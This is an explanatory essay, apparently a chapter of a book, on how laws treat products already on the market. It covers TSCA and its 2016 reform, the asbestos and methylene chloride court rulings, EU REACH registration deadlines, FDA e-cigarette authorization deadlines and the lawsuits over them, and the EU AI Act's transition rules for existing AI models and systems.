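Congress exempted old industrial chemicals five months after it exempted old medical devices. The Toxic Substances Control Act of October 1976 covers substances such as solvents and flame retardants, but not pesticides, food additives, drugs or cosmetics, which have their own laws. A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before making or importing a new chemical and describe its structure and expected uses. It had to submit any safety data it held, but did not have to run tests. If EPA did nothing for 90 days, production could start without the agency's approval.

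The act required even less for existing chemicals. EPA compiled an inventory of chemicals in commerce, and makers did not have to file a notice for a chemical on the list. According to GAO, 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when EPA began to review new ones in 1979. Their makers did not have to prove anything or supply safety data to keep selling them.

### What EPA had to prove

To restrict an existing chemical, EPA had to show that it presented an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. GAO reports that the agency believed this required extensive cost-benefit analysis. EPA also had to choose the least burdensome restriction that would give adequate protection, and a court could strike down the rule if substantial evidence did not support it. The 1962 drug law also used the phrase "substantial evidence," but it required that evidence from a company that wanted to keep its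 product on sale, not from the agency that wanted to restrict it.

GAO's *Chemical Regulation* explains that before EPA could ask companies for toxicity and exposure data, it had to demonstrate certain risks or show that a chemical's production and human exposure were large enough to warrant tests. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2005) cites GAO's finding that EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had internally reviewed about 2 percent of them.

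To suspend a chemical in an emergency, EPA had to sue and persuade a federal judge that the chemical was an imminent hazard, whereas British officials could suspend a medicine on their own authority.

### The asbestos ban

EPA spent ten years on a rule for asbestos, a mineral fiber that manufacturers put in insulation, brakes and cement pipe, even though it was already well known to cause cancer. EPA's *Asbestos* (1989), issued that July, prohibited the manufacture, import, processing and sale of almost all asbestos products in stages through the 1990s. The agency estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

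Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. They objected mainly that EPA had compared a total ban with no further regulation and had skipped the options in between, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses. The court read "least burdensome" to mean that EPA had to start with the mildest option and work upward, weighing the costs and benefits of each, until it reached one that reduced the risk enough.

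The court also faulted EPA for giving too little attention to substitutes. Some of these might cause cancer, and non-asbestos brakes might stop cars less well. The court further objected that EPA had revised its exposure estimates after the hearings, when companies could no longer challenge the new method.

The court also objected to the cost. EPA's figures imply an average of roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved across the whole rule, but the judges looked at products one at a time, and some bans cost far more per life. Replacing asbestos pipe would cost $128 million to $227 million and save about three lives, or at least $43 million for each. The court remarked that toothpicks would kill more Americans over the same 13 years than the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. The comparison was somewhat unfair to EPA, which had counted only the benefits it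 expected before 2000, although asbestos diseases take decades to appear. But EPA had chosen that cutoff, and the court would not let it use vague later benefits to make up for a weak calculation.

The surviving parts of the ban covered new uses of asbestos and products that companies had already stopped making, so EPA could keep discontinued products from coming back but could not remove those still on sale.

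EPA took the decision as a warning. Rothschild (2024) writes that the law was long considered to have little practical effect, and that after 1991 the agency never tried to ban another chemical under the original act. By GAO's count, EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under the act: asbestos, PCBs (a class of industrial fluids), certain aerosol propellants, dioxin wastes and a chromium compound used in cooling towers. Congress had required the PCB rule in the act itself.

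The court was only partly responsible. All five rules came before its decision, so EPA had issued only five in the act's first 15 years. Around 1980 it had enough staff and money to start only two or three such actions a year. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) blamed both high legal standards and EPA's preference for using other environmental laws. Lawsuits by sick workers did more than the act to drive asbestos out of American products.

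### What changed in 2016

Congress rewrote the law in June 2016 with support from both parties. EPA must now make a finding on each new chemical before production can start, which makes the process for new chemicals much closer to licensing. Existing chemicals still do not need permission, but EPA has to review them over time.

First, EPA had to find out which chemicals companies still used. Companies reported what they had made, imported or processed in the ten years before the reform. By February 2019, 40,655 of the 86,228 chemicals on the inventory counted as active. A company that wants to bring back an inactive chemical has to notify EPA. As with Britain's licenses of right, this process cleared thousands of unused entries but removed little or nothing from the market.

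EPA then ranks chemicals. A chemical that may present an unreasonable risk becomes a high priority, and EPA must evaluate it. The law required at least 20 such evaluations to be under way by the end of 2019, and each time EPA finishes one it has to start another. The timetable for a single chemical runs as follows:

1. EPA decides whether the chemical is a high priority, which takes 9 to 12 months.
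2. It completes a risk evaluation within three years, or three and a half with an extension.
3. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it issues a final rule within two years, which it can extend by up to two more.
4. A ban must generally start to take effect within five years of the rule.

Even if EPA meets every deadline and takes no extension, a dangerous chemical can stay in use for about 11 years after the process starts.

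The reform also reduced what EPA has to prove, though the burden of proof still rests with the agency. EPA now decides whether a risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or non-risk factors" (EPA, *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, 2024). It still considers costs when it chooses a restriction, but Congress repealed the "least burdensome" requirement that had defeated the asbestos ban. EPA can also order companies to test a chemical when it needs data for an evaluation, without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous.

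### Evaluations and rules since the reform

EPA chose its first ten chemicals to review in December 2016 and eventually found that all ten posed an unreasonable risk in at least some uses. It published the first evaluation, of the solvent methylene chloride, in June 2020, about when all ten evaluations were due. It issued the main rules, which covered five of the chemicals, in 2024.

| Chemical | Final rule | What has happened since |
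|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile asbestos | March 2024 | In force; a court dismissed all challenges in November 2026 |
| Methylene chloride | May 2024 | A court struck it down in September 2026 |
| Trichloroethylene | December 2024 | EPA said it would revise the rule |
| Perchloroethylene | December 2024 | EPA planned to finish a revised rule in 2027 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | December 2024 | EPA planned a revised rule, and a court put the challenge on hold |

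EPA has also issued narrower rules under separate provisions, including a 2019 ban on consumer paint strippers that contain methylene chloride and restrictions on five chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things.

Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, a law firm's review from mid-2026, lists three more chemicals for which EPA still had to issue final rules and fourteen for which it still had to propose them. Including the five in the table, EPA had found in ten years that a little over 20 chemicals pose an unreasonable risk, or about one in 2,000 of those in active use. EPA chose these chemicals because they looked worrying, so the share can't be used to estimate how many of the rest pose such a risk. Most of the rest may well be harmless, but no one has been required to show that they are.

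The asbestos rule bans the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. The largest use was in chlorine plants, which run salt water through asbestos diaphragms. Imports for that purpose had to stop almost immediately, but a company that converts several plants may take up to 12 years to finish. EPA moved to reconsider the rule in 2025 but dropped the plan that July.

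The rule's opponents challenged it in the same court that had struck down the 1989 ban. According to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), a campaign group that had sued for a stricter rule, EPA's lawyer told the judges at the June 2026 hearing that if the agency could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical. The court did not resolve that question, because Judge Engelhardt (2026) held in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that Olin, the only directly regulated company in the case, had withdrawn in May. The industry associations spent about one sentence of their opening brief on whether the rule harmed them or their members, and did not show which companies belonged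 to them.

The ban therefore stands, 35 years after the court rejected the first one, but no court has ruled on whether EPA justified it. The act gives challengers only 60 days to petition against a new rule, so it is too late for another chemical company to file a better petition. EPA could still amend the rule.

### The methylene chloride decision

Two months earlier, different judges of the same court had struck down the methylene chloride rule on its merits. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) recounts that EPA's 2020 evaluation covered 53 uses of the solvent and found an unreasonable risk in 47. Under the next administration, EPA issued a single finding for the chemical as a whole. According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), the 2024 rule banned 40 of the uses and put strict controls on the other 13, including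 an exposure limit of 2 parts per million over an eight-hour day, compared with the general workplace limit of 25.

The court held that EPA must assess each use separately and may restrict a chemical only as far as necessary to remove the unreasonable risk. It also found no substantial evidence for EPA's assumption that workers do not wear protective equipment. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) points out that the substantial-evidence standard is more demanding than the one federal agencies ordinarily face.

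Judging each use of a chemical separately has some merit, since a solvent that is deadly in a bathroom may be manageable in a sealed factory system. But the same person can encounter a chemical through several uses, and reviewing each use alone can miss the combined dose. It also multiplies EPA's work. The drug panels of the 1960s also judged each claim on a label separately, but a drug company lost any claim it could not support, while a chemical company keeps a use unless EPA can show that it poses an unreasonable risk.

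EPA had already moved in the same direction. Mondaq's *EPA to Revise TSCA Risk Evaluation Framework for Existing Chemicals in 2026* describes a September 2025 proposal that would require a separate finding for each use and let EPA assume that workers in most workplaces wear the required equipment. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* reports that the agency planned to issue the final version in April 2026. Borst's *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals* (2026) reports that the agency also postponed worker-protection deadlines for two chemicals in July 2026.

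Courts can also require EPA to consider broader restrictions. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit told EPA to reconsider its rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because the agency had not adequately addressed exposure through waste and sewage sludge. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* explains that the existing restrictions stay in force in the meantime because both sides asked for this.

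### Europe's registration deadlines

The European Union at first had a similar exemption. Since September 1981 it had required companies to notify authorities of new chemicals, but it exempted about 100,000 older ones, which officials could choose to assess. From 1993 officials picked 141 of these for priority assessment, but the work went slowly. The exemption also gave companies a reason to keep using old substances, as such exemptions usually do.

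The EU abandoned this approach with a regulation called REACH, which took effect in June 2007. Under its "no data, no market" rule, a company that makes or imports a ton or more of a substance each year has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its properties. Existing substances could stay on sale during a transition period if the company had pre-registered them by December 1, 2008.

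| Deadline to register | Existing substances covered, by a company's yearly volume |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2010 | 1,000 tons or more, plus some of the most hazardous at lower volumes, such as known carcinogens from one ton |
| May 31, 2013 | 100 tons or more |
| May 31, 2018 | One ton or more |

A company that missed its deadline could no longer lawfully make or import the substance in those quantities, and the EU did not have to show that the substance was dangerous. The deadlines spread the files over a decade, starting with the chemicals most likely to matter, so the EU did not have to process them all at once. Companies that sold the same substance had to register jointly and share the cost of animal tests, which avoided the kind of monopoly that made colchicine so expensive in the United States.

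Companies pre-registered about 143,000 substances, many of them only as a precaution, since pre-registration was free. By the last deadline, some 13,600 companies had registered 21,551. Many of the other 120,000 were never sold in the EU in quantities of a ton or more, so their absence does not mean that REACH drove them off the market. REACH created a public database with at least some safety information on more than 21,000 chemicals, whereas EPA had required tests for about 200 in its first three decades.

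The main criticism is that many of the files were poor. Before issuing a registration number, the agency checked that each file was complete, at first mostly by computer, but not that its contents were adequate. The law required it to examine only 5 percent of files more closely, and it found missing data in most of the files it examined. German government scientists reported in 2015 that more than half of the files they had screened for the highest-volume chemicals broke the data rules on at least one point. Many companies had filled gaps by arguing that their substance resembled an already tested one, much as device makers relied on predicates. This method can be scientifically sound and avoids animal tests, but it needs a justification that files often lacked.

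A company with a deficient file usually kept its registration while it argued with the agency or ran the missing tests. REACH required sellers to produce the evidence, but the agency still had to identify what was deficient. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of files the agency had to check from 5 to 20 percent.

Registration is not approval, and officials who want to restrict a registered chemical generally still have to show that its risk is unacceptable. REACH requires something closer to a license only for the worst substances. The EU puts them on a list with a "sunset date", after which a company can use them only with an authorization. The applicant has to show either that it adequately controls the risk or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. If it applies at least 18 months before the sunset date, it can keep using the substance until the European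 Commission decides.

Chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating, could stay in use for more than three years after its September 2017 sunset date because an application was pending. A group of suppliers had applied in 2015 to cover a very wide range of uses, and the European Commission did not decide until December 2020, when it granted most of the request. In April 2023 the EU's highest court annulled much of that authorization because the Commission had granted it without the information the law required. The court left the annulled part in effect for up to another year so that users would not have to stop at once.

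## E-cigarettes: an application deadline for products on sale

E-cigarettes in the United States eventually faced an application deadline much like those in REACH, though Congress had not planned one. The tobacco law banned e-cigarettes that the FDA had not authorized, but the FDA chose not to enforce the ban, and a federal judge then set the deadline.

### The 2007 cut-off date

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of June 2009 gave the FDA authority over cigarettes, cigarette tobacco, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco. It exempted products on the US market on February 15, 2007 from review before sale. Any later product was "new" and needed the FDA's authorization. Sponsors had introduced an earlier version of the bill on that 2007 date, so a company could not qualify for the exemption by rushing products into shops while Congress debated.

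A company could show that its product was substantially equivalent to one on sale on the cut-off date, much as device makers do, or ask the FDA to exempt it from that comparison. Otherwise it had to file a full application showing that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The company bears the burden of proof, because the FDA must refuse an application that doesn't show this. The FDA weighs how likely smokers are to switch to the product against how likely people who use no tobacco, especially teenagers, are to take it up. It has 180 days to decide.

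The FDA can withdraw an authorization. It can also suspend one temporarily, after an informal hearing, if the product would probably cause serious harm beyond what tobacco products ordinarily cause.

Under the act's own transition period, a product launched between the cut-off date and March 22, 2011 could stay on sale if the company filed a report claiming substantial equivalence by then. The product could remain on sale until the FDA ruled against it, so a slow review benefited the seller.

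The exemption covered some of the most harmful consumer products ever sold. A cigarette from 2007 needs no authorization, although the FDA can set standards for it, while the maker of a substitute launched later has to show that it merits authorization. Peter Huber objected to the same unequal treatment of old and new products in the case of saccharin and aspartame. His objection has some force for e-cigarettes, which appear to be less harmful for a smoker who switches completely. But his comparison between old and new products leaves out teenagers who would otherwise have used neither.

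### How almost every e-cigarette became unlawful

The 2009 act did not mention e-cigarettes, but it let the FDA extend the law to other tobacco products by regulation. The agency did so in *Deeming Tobacco Products To Be Subject to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2016), known as the deeming rule. The rule took effect on August 8, 2016, and brought about 25,000 products under the law, including e-cigarettes, cigars, and pipe and hookah tobacco.

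The cut-off date stayed at February 15, 2007. The law firm Venable (2016) pointed out that most vapor products had reached the market well after that date, so virtually all of them would need a full application, the most demanding route. The act's transition period had ended in 2011 and did not cover them. Almost every e-cigarette in American shops therefore became unlawful on August 8, 2016, and the FDA could ask a court to seize them or stop their sale.

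The agency instead used its enforcement discretion, as it had for unapproved old drugs. It promised to temporarily take no action against products already on sale that day, and it changed the terms twice in the following year.

| Source of the deadline | When a full application for an e-cigarette was due | How long the product could stay on sale during review |
|---|---|---|
| Deeming rule, May 2016 | August 2018 | One year |
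| FDA guidance, May 2017 | November 2018 | One year |
| FDA guidance, August 2017 | 2022 | Until the FDA decided, with no limit |
| Court order, July 2019 | May 2020, later September 2020 | Up to one year |

E-cigarettes launched after August 8, 2016 got no such promise. The FDA sent warning letters to some of their sellers, including sellers of the liquids "Cherri Bombz" and "Heavy Custard Unicorn Cake".

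The largest change, shown in the third row, postponed the application deadline by almost four years and removed the limit on sales during review. The number of high school students who reported using e-cigarettes rose by more than 75 percent between 2017 and 2018. The FDA called this an epidemic and said it was reconsidering the extension.

### The lawsuit against the extension

The American Academy of Pediatrics, other health groups and several doctors sued the FDA in 2018. The agency replied that courts cannot review a decision not to enforce the law, citing the Supreme Court's 1985 ruling.

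Judge Paul Grimm of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected that defense in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019). He accepted that the FDA could choose which violators to pursue, but found that it had suspended the whole requirement for at least five years. He compared the policy to prosecutors announcing that they would charge nobody with a certain crime for a period of time. Under the act, the FDA "shall" decide on applications within 180 days, and he held that the agency could not set this duty aside. The agency had also skipped the public notice and comment required for such a change. He struck down the extension on May 15, 2019.

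In *Cutler v. Hayes*, the case about ineffective nonprescription drugs, the court had refused to order enforcement. The two rulings are compatible because the plaintiffs in *Cutler* wanted the FDA to act against individual sellers, whereas the pediatricians wanted it to run the review that Congress had ordered.

Striking down the extension left every e-cigarette maker that had relied on it late, because the earlier deadlines had already passed. The health groups proposed giving companies 120 days to apply. The FDA suggested ten months, warning that so short a deadline could clear the market abruptly and drive former smokers back to cigarettes. Manufacturers said they could not finish their applications without more formal guidance.

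Grimm had little sympathy for the manufacturers. In his July 2019 order he noted that the FDA had authorized more than 1,000 tobacco products since 2013 without the additional rules they were asking for. He found that the industry had purposely avoided applying, and expected it to keep using every available delay until it faced a deadline. The order had four parts:

1. Companies had ten months to apply for products that were on sale on August 8, 2016.
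2. The FDA could take enforcement action, at its discretion, against products whose makers missed the deadline.
3. A product whose maker applied in time could stay on sale for up to a year while the FDA considered it.
4. The FDA could excuse particular products from the deadline for good cause.

The deadline was originally May 12, 2020, but the court moved it to September 9, 2020, after the coronavirus pandemic began. The second part of the order let the FDA decide whether to remove a product whose maker had never applied, and the agency's decisions have shaped the market ever since.

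### The flood of applications

According to GAO's *Tobacco Products* (2026), the FDA received just over 1,000 tobacco applications in 2018 and 2019, and more than 25 million in the next two years. Mitch Zeller, who then ran the FDA's tobacco center, reported in *Perspective* (2021) that the agency had received applications for more than 6.5 million products by the deadline.

These totals greatly overstate the number of distinct e-cigarettes, because the FDA counts each combination of flavor, nicotine strength and bottle size as a product. A shop that mixes 200 flavors in ten strengths and five sizes has 10,000 products. One company accounted for about 4.5 million of the products submitted by the deadline. A later filing, also from one company, covered about 17 million. Together the two make up more than 80 percent of the nearly 26 million products that the FDA (2023) reported in March of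 that year.

That total also includes nearly a million products made with synthetic nicotine. These products did not meet the legal definition of a tobacco product until 2022, when Congress expanded the definition and set a separate application deadline of May 14 for them.

The FDA rejected most of the products without judging whether they benefited public health. It first checks whether an application has the minimum contents, and refuses to accept it if it doesn't. It then makes a preliminary scientific check, and refuses to file the application if necessary information is missing. Only applications that pass both checks get a substantive review. Both huge filings failed because they lacked adequate environmental assessments, the larger at the first check and the smaller at the second. The FDA's *PMTA Metrics for Acceptance, Filing and Review/Action Phases* gives counts for each stage,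 which the agency considers accurate to within about 10 percent.

| Outcome for e-cigarette products, October 2019 to September 2024 | Products |
|---|---|
| Applications received | 26.6 million |
| Refused at the first check | 19.6 million |
| Refused at the second check | 5.2 million |
| Denied after review | 1.3 million |
| Authorized | 34 |

The FDA authorized about one product in every 780,000 that companies submitted. That ratio is a poor measure of how strict the agency was, since filing for another bottle size cost some sellers almost nothing and could protect sales for a year. The basic checks let the FDA dispose of about 25 million products with little work. EPA's pesticide office, by contrast, had been less strict with old files and still fell decades behind.

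When the court's year ended on September 9, 2021, the FDA had acted on about 93 percent of the products submitted on time. It had issued 132 denial orders covering more than 946,000 flavored products. The remaining 450,000 or so products were still undecided, and the agency had not authorized any e-cigarette through a full application. By the end of that month, it had denied roughly 250,000 more products.

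Zeller acknowledged that every unauthorized product was now unlawful, but said that the FDA could not act against all of them. Its highest priorities were products whose makers had never applied or had been denied, and so had no application pending. In practice, a pending application therefore still protected a product after the court's one-year period had expired.

The undecided products mattered disproportionately because they included leading brands. According to CSP Daily News, the FDA regularly updated the court on eight brands, including Juul and Vuse, that had met the deadline and had a significant share of sales. The FDA had decided 185 of those brands' 186 applications by July 2024, almost three years after the one-year review period ended.

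GAO found that from 2018 to 2025 the FDA took an average of 507 days to complete a review. Almost 132,000 of the applications from 2020 and 2021 still had no completed review at the end of 2025. The tobacco company Altria (2026) alleges in a lawsuit that the agency has never met the 180-day limit, even for the products the act covered from the start.

### Juul

Juul went on sale in 2015 and became the brand most closely associated with teenage vaping. Its maker applied before the court's deadline, and the product stayed on the market during the review. In June 2022 the FDA denied the application and ordered Juul off the market, saying the company's toxicology data were insufficient and partly conflicting.

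Juul sued, and a federal appeals court halted the order the next day. In July the FDA suspended its order so that it could review the application again. In *FDA's Continued Delays in Reviewing Juul's Marketing Applications Are Unacceptable*, a statement for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, Richardson (2024) complained that the agency had taken nearly two more years only to cancel its denial and return the application to pending status.

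The FDA authorized Juul's device and its tobacco and menthol refills in July 2025. The company had shown that adults who vaped menthol were significantly more likely to cut down on or quit cigarettes than those who vaped tobacco flavors (Perrone 2026, *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*). When it was authorized, Juul had been on sale for nearly nine years since the deeming rule made it unlawful, and formal interruptions had not stopped sales. The decision suggests that an early ban would have removed a product that met the standard. It also came long after teenage use peaked, and an earlier review might have limited that use.

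### A dispute over the evidence

Most denials were for flavored products. The FDA reasoned that flavors attract teenagers, so a flavored e-cigarette had to help adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavored one would. In August 2021, it announced that the evidence would probably have to come from a randomized trial or a study that followed users over time, although it did not rule out other robust evidence.

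Companies had filed their applications eleven months earlier. Triton Distribution and Vapetasia had applied to sell nicotine liquids with names such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". According to Tobacco Control Laws, they submitted existing studies and plans for keeping the liquids away from minors. The FDA denied the applications soon after its announcement. The Fifth Circuit agreed with the companies' argument that the agency had told applicants they would not need long studies of their own, and had then denied their applications for lacking such studies.

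The Supreme Court overturned that decision on April 2, 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. The vote was 9 to 0, according to SCOTUSblog's case page, and Justice Alito wrote the opinion. An agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change, explain it, and consider those who relied on the old position. The Court held that the FDA had not broken this rule, because its earlier guidance had never promised that weaker evidence would be enough.

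The Court did not settle whether it mattered that the FDA had called marketing plans important and then had not considered these companies' plans. The FDA argued that this made no difference because it had rejected other firms' applications after reading very similar plans. The justices found that the Fifth Circuit had applied the wrong test to this argument and told it to reconsider. WLF (2025), a legal group that supported the companies, called the ruling a setback.

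The companies' complaint seems stronger as policy than it proved in law. Upjohn had made a similar objection over Panalba, but it had known for years that it needed controlled studies. An e-cigarette maker that first learned in August 2021 what evidence it probably needed could not have completed a long study before the year of protected sales ended. But the 2009 act had always required proof of a public health benefit, and companies had sold these products for years without gathering much evidence of one.

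After the FDA's victory, the Fifth Circuit struck down another group of denials on a different ground in *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026), decided on August 19, 2026. The court held that the requirement to outperform tobacco flavors was in effect a new rule, which the FDA should have published for comment first instead of adopting it by deciding individual applications. *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) puts the number of products at more than 1.2 million. If that is right, the court undid most of the 1.3 million denials in the FDA's count and sent the applications back to the agency six years after the deadline.

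The FDA lost to the pediatricians in 2019 partly because it had extended its deadline without public comment. It lost again in 2026, to the vape companies, because it had set its standard of evidence without public comment. The agency had four years between the deeming rule and the September 2020 deadline to write that standard into a rule.

The FDA had meanwhile relaxed the standard for one company, Glas. On May 5, 2026, it authorized four Glas e-cigarettes, including the first fruit flavors. The company's data did not show that its mango and blueberry flavors helped smokers significantly more than a tobacco flavor did. In a memo that Perrone describes, the FDA said Glas did not have to show this, because young people were unlikely to use a device that requires each user to unlock it.

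### Unauthorized products still on sale

More than 6,000 types of e-cigarette were on sale in the United States in March 2026, and the FDA had authorized 39, according to GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026). In *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them* (2026), Richard Burr, a former senator from North Carolina, cites an estimate that 86 percent of American e-cigarettes are illicit. Burr's opinion article favors faster authorization, but GAO's count also implies that only a small share of the types on sale are authorized.

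Many sellers never tried to comply. By September 2021 the FDA had sent warning letters to 170 firms that had listed more than 17 million products with the agency but had not applied for authorization to sell any of them. A warning letter has few consequences for the recipient unless a penalty, seizure or court order follows. GAO's *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has taken 88 civil and criminal enforcement actions since October 2021 and has helped seize 3 million unauthorized products.

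Burr blames the FDA's slow reviews, which he says leave smokers to choose between cigarettes and the black market. Health groups blame weak enforcement. Each problem probably makes the other worse, since a company that waits for a decision loses customers to rivals that ignore the law. But faster reviews would not stop firms that never apply, and the application deadline had no effect on those firms unless the FDA enforced it.

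Under guidelines issued in May 2026, the FDA gives low priority to enforcement against products whose applications have passed its initial checks and been pending for more than 180 days. It concentrates instead on products with features likely to appeal to minors. The 180-day limit was supposed to make the agency decide quickly, but under this policy sellers benefit when it misses the limit. At the average review time of 507 days, a typical product under review would be a low enforcement priority for almost eleven months.

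The policy surprised senior officials in the FDA's tobacco center, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches onto US market* (2026). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids objected that the agency had again skipped public comment, and that filing an application does not give a company the legal right to sell. By July the American Academy of Pediatrics was back in court as part of a coalition (listed in AJMC, 2026), arguing that the new guidelines violate the same tobacco law. On September 28 the FDA (2026) announced that it would also consider changing its application rules.

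## Existing models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, includes deadlines for existing AI products, whereas a judge set the application deadline for American e-cigarette makers. The Act does not require a license or other official approval to release a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots that can perform a wide range of tasks. But the model's provider, the firm that develops it and offers it under its own name, must meet certain obligations, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces through its AI Office. The Act therefore needed rules for models released before those obligations began.

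### What Article 111 requires

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, the finished applications that contain them. *Article 111* sets the rules for models and systems that were already on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 8, 2026, changed the dates for high-risk systems and added the rule in the last row of the table.

| Product | On the EU market or in use before | What the Act requires |
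|---|---|---|
| AI components of certain large EU databases, such as those for visas and borders | August 2, 2027 | Compliance by December 31, 2030 |
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 | Compliance only if the design changes significantly from that date |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Compliance only if the design changes significantly from that date |
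| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Compliance by August 2, 2030, even if the design stays the same |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | Compliance by August 2, 2027 |
| Systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text | August 2, 2026 | Machine-readable marking of their output by December 2, 2026 |

Private buyers' high-risk systems get the most generous treatment. A new one will have to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. An older one is exempt until its design changes significantly, much as American power plants were exempt until their owners modified them. (US bills of 2026 use a comparable test of substantial modification.)

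The 2026 amendment widened this exemption by moving the cut-off date, which was originally August 2, 2026. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and they moved the cut-off to match. A system launched in the extra 16 months, or 24 months for regulated products, can now stay on sale indefinitely without meeting the rules if its design does not change and it is not meant for public authorities.

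According to the amending law's preamble, the date of the first unit applies to every later unit of the same type and model. A firm that sells one unit on December 1, 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design under the exemption for years. The US tobacco law prevented a rush to sell before the cut-off by setting a date more than two years in the past, whereas the EU gave companies well over a year's notice. The exemption also gives firms a reason to delay safety improvements that might count as significant changes. Few exempt systems are likely to last as long as a coal boiler, because software needs frequent updates, but minor updates do not end the exemption.

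Generators of synthetic content got only four extra months. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that the extension covered only the machine-readable mark. Other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, applied to both old and new systems from August 2, 2026.

The Act's outright prohibitions apply to all AI systems, regardless of when they reached the market, according to a European Commission FAQ (2025). The July 2026 amendment added a prohibition on systems that generate sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, which has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers systems intended for that purpose and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material because the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

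### When a model is "placed on the market"

Whether a general-purpose model qualifies for the two-year transition period depends on when its provider placed it on the market. The Act defines this as first making the model available in the EU for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples such as offering access through an API, posting the model for download, or building it into a chatbot or mobile app. Internal use also counts if it is essential to providing a service to others or affects people's rights in the EU.

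The definition refers to the first time a particular model becomes available, so the compliance date depends on the model, not its provider. A company that had sold AI models in Europe for years had to comply immediately for any new model it released from August 2, 2025, even if the transition period still covered its older ones. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to check each model separately and document why they think the transition period covers it.

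It therefore matters where one model ends and the next begins. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, the main round of training that builds its general abilities. Anything the same provider later develops from that run is still the same model, including work done after release. The guidelines apply the transition period to an older model "throughout [its] entire lifecycle".

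The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Three examples

Suppose a firm called Cedar trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations, offered it to European customers in March 2025 and has not changed it since. Cedar has until August 2, 2027 to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

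Cedar also has duties that apply only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Cedar would have to prove otherwise. By the same deadline, Cedar has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack.

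Some of this may be impossible for a model several years old. Cedar may have no record of where some of its data came from, and it cannot remove a single book from a trained model. The guidelines do not require retraining, or "unlearning" of particular data, where this is impossible for past actions, where information about the data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Cedar must disclose and justify any such gap in its copyright policy and data summary. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, finds the final version more explicit about the requirements for older models. The exception for past training does not excuse Cedar from testing how dangerous the model is now.

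In the second example, another firm, Maple, modifies Cedar's model in 2026 and sells the result. Maple becomes the provider of a new model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Cedar's model, a third is 10²⁵ operations. If Maple uses 10²³, or about 0.3 percent of the original computation, it probably takes on none of a model provider's duties, and Cedar's deadline stays the same.

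The threshold is a fraction because the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the amount of data, D. If Maple trains the same model on additional data D′, the ratio of new to original computation is ND′/ND = D′/D. Maple therefore crosses the threshold if it uses more than roughly a third as much data as Cedar did, whatever the model's size. If Cedar has not disclosed its figure and Maple cannot estimate it, the threshold falls to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is a third of what it would otherwise be.

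If Maple exceeds the threshold, it has placed a new model on the market after August 2025 and has to comply at once. Its documentation, copyright policy and data summary only have to cover the modification. But because Cedar's original was a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that Maple's version is one too. Maple must therefore notify the Commission and assess the risks. It may have to do so without good documentation of the original, which Cedar does not have to provide until August 2027.

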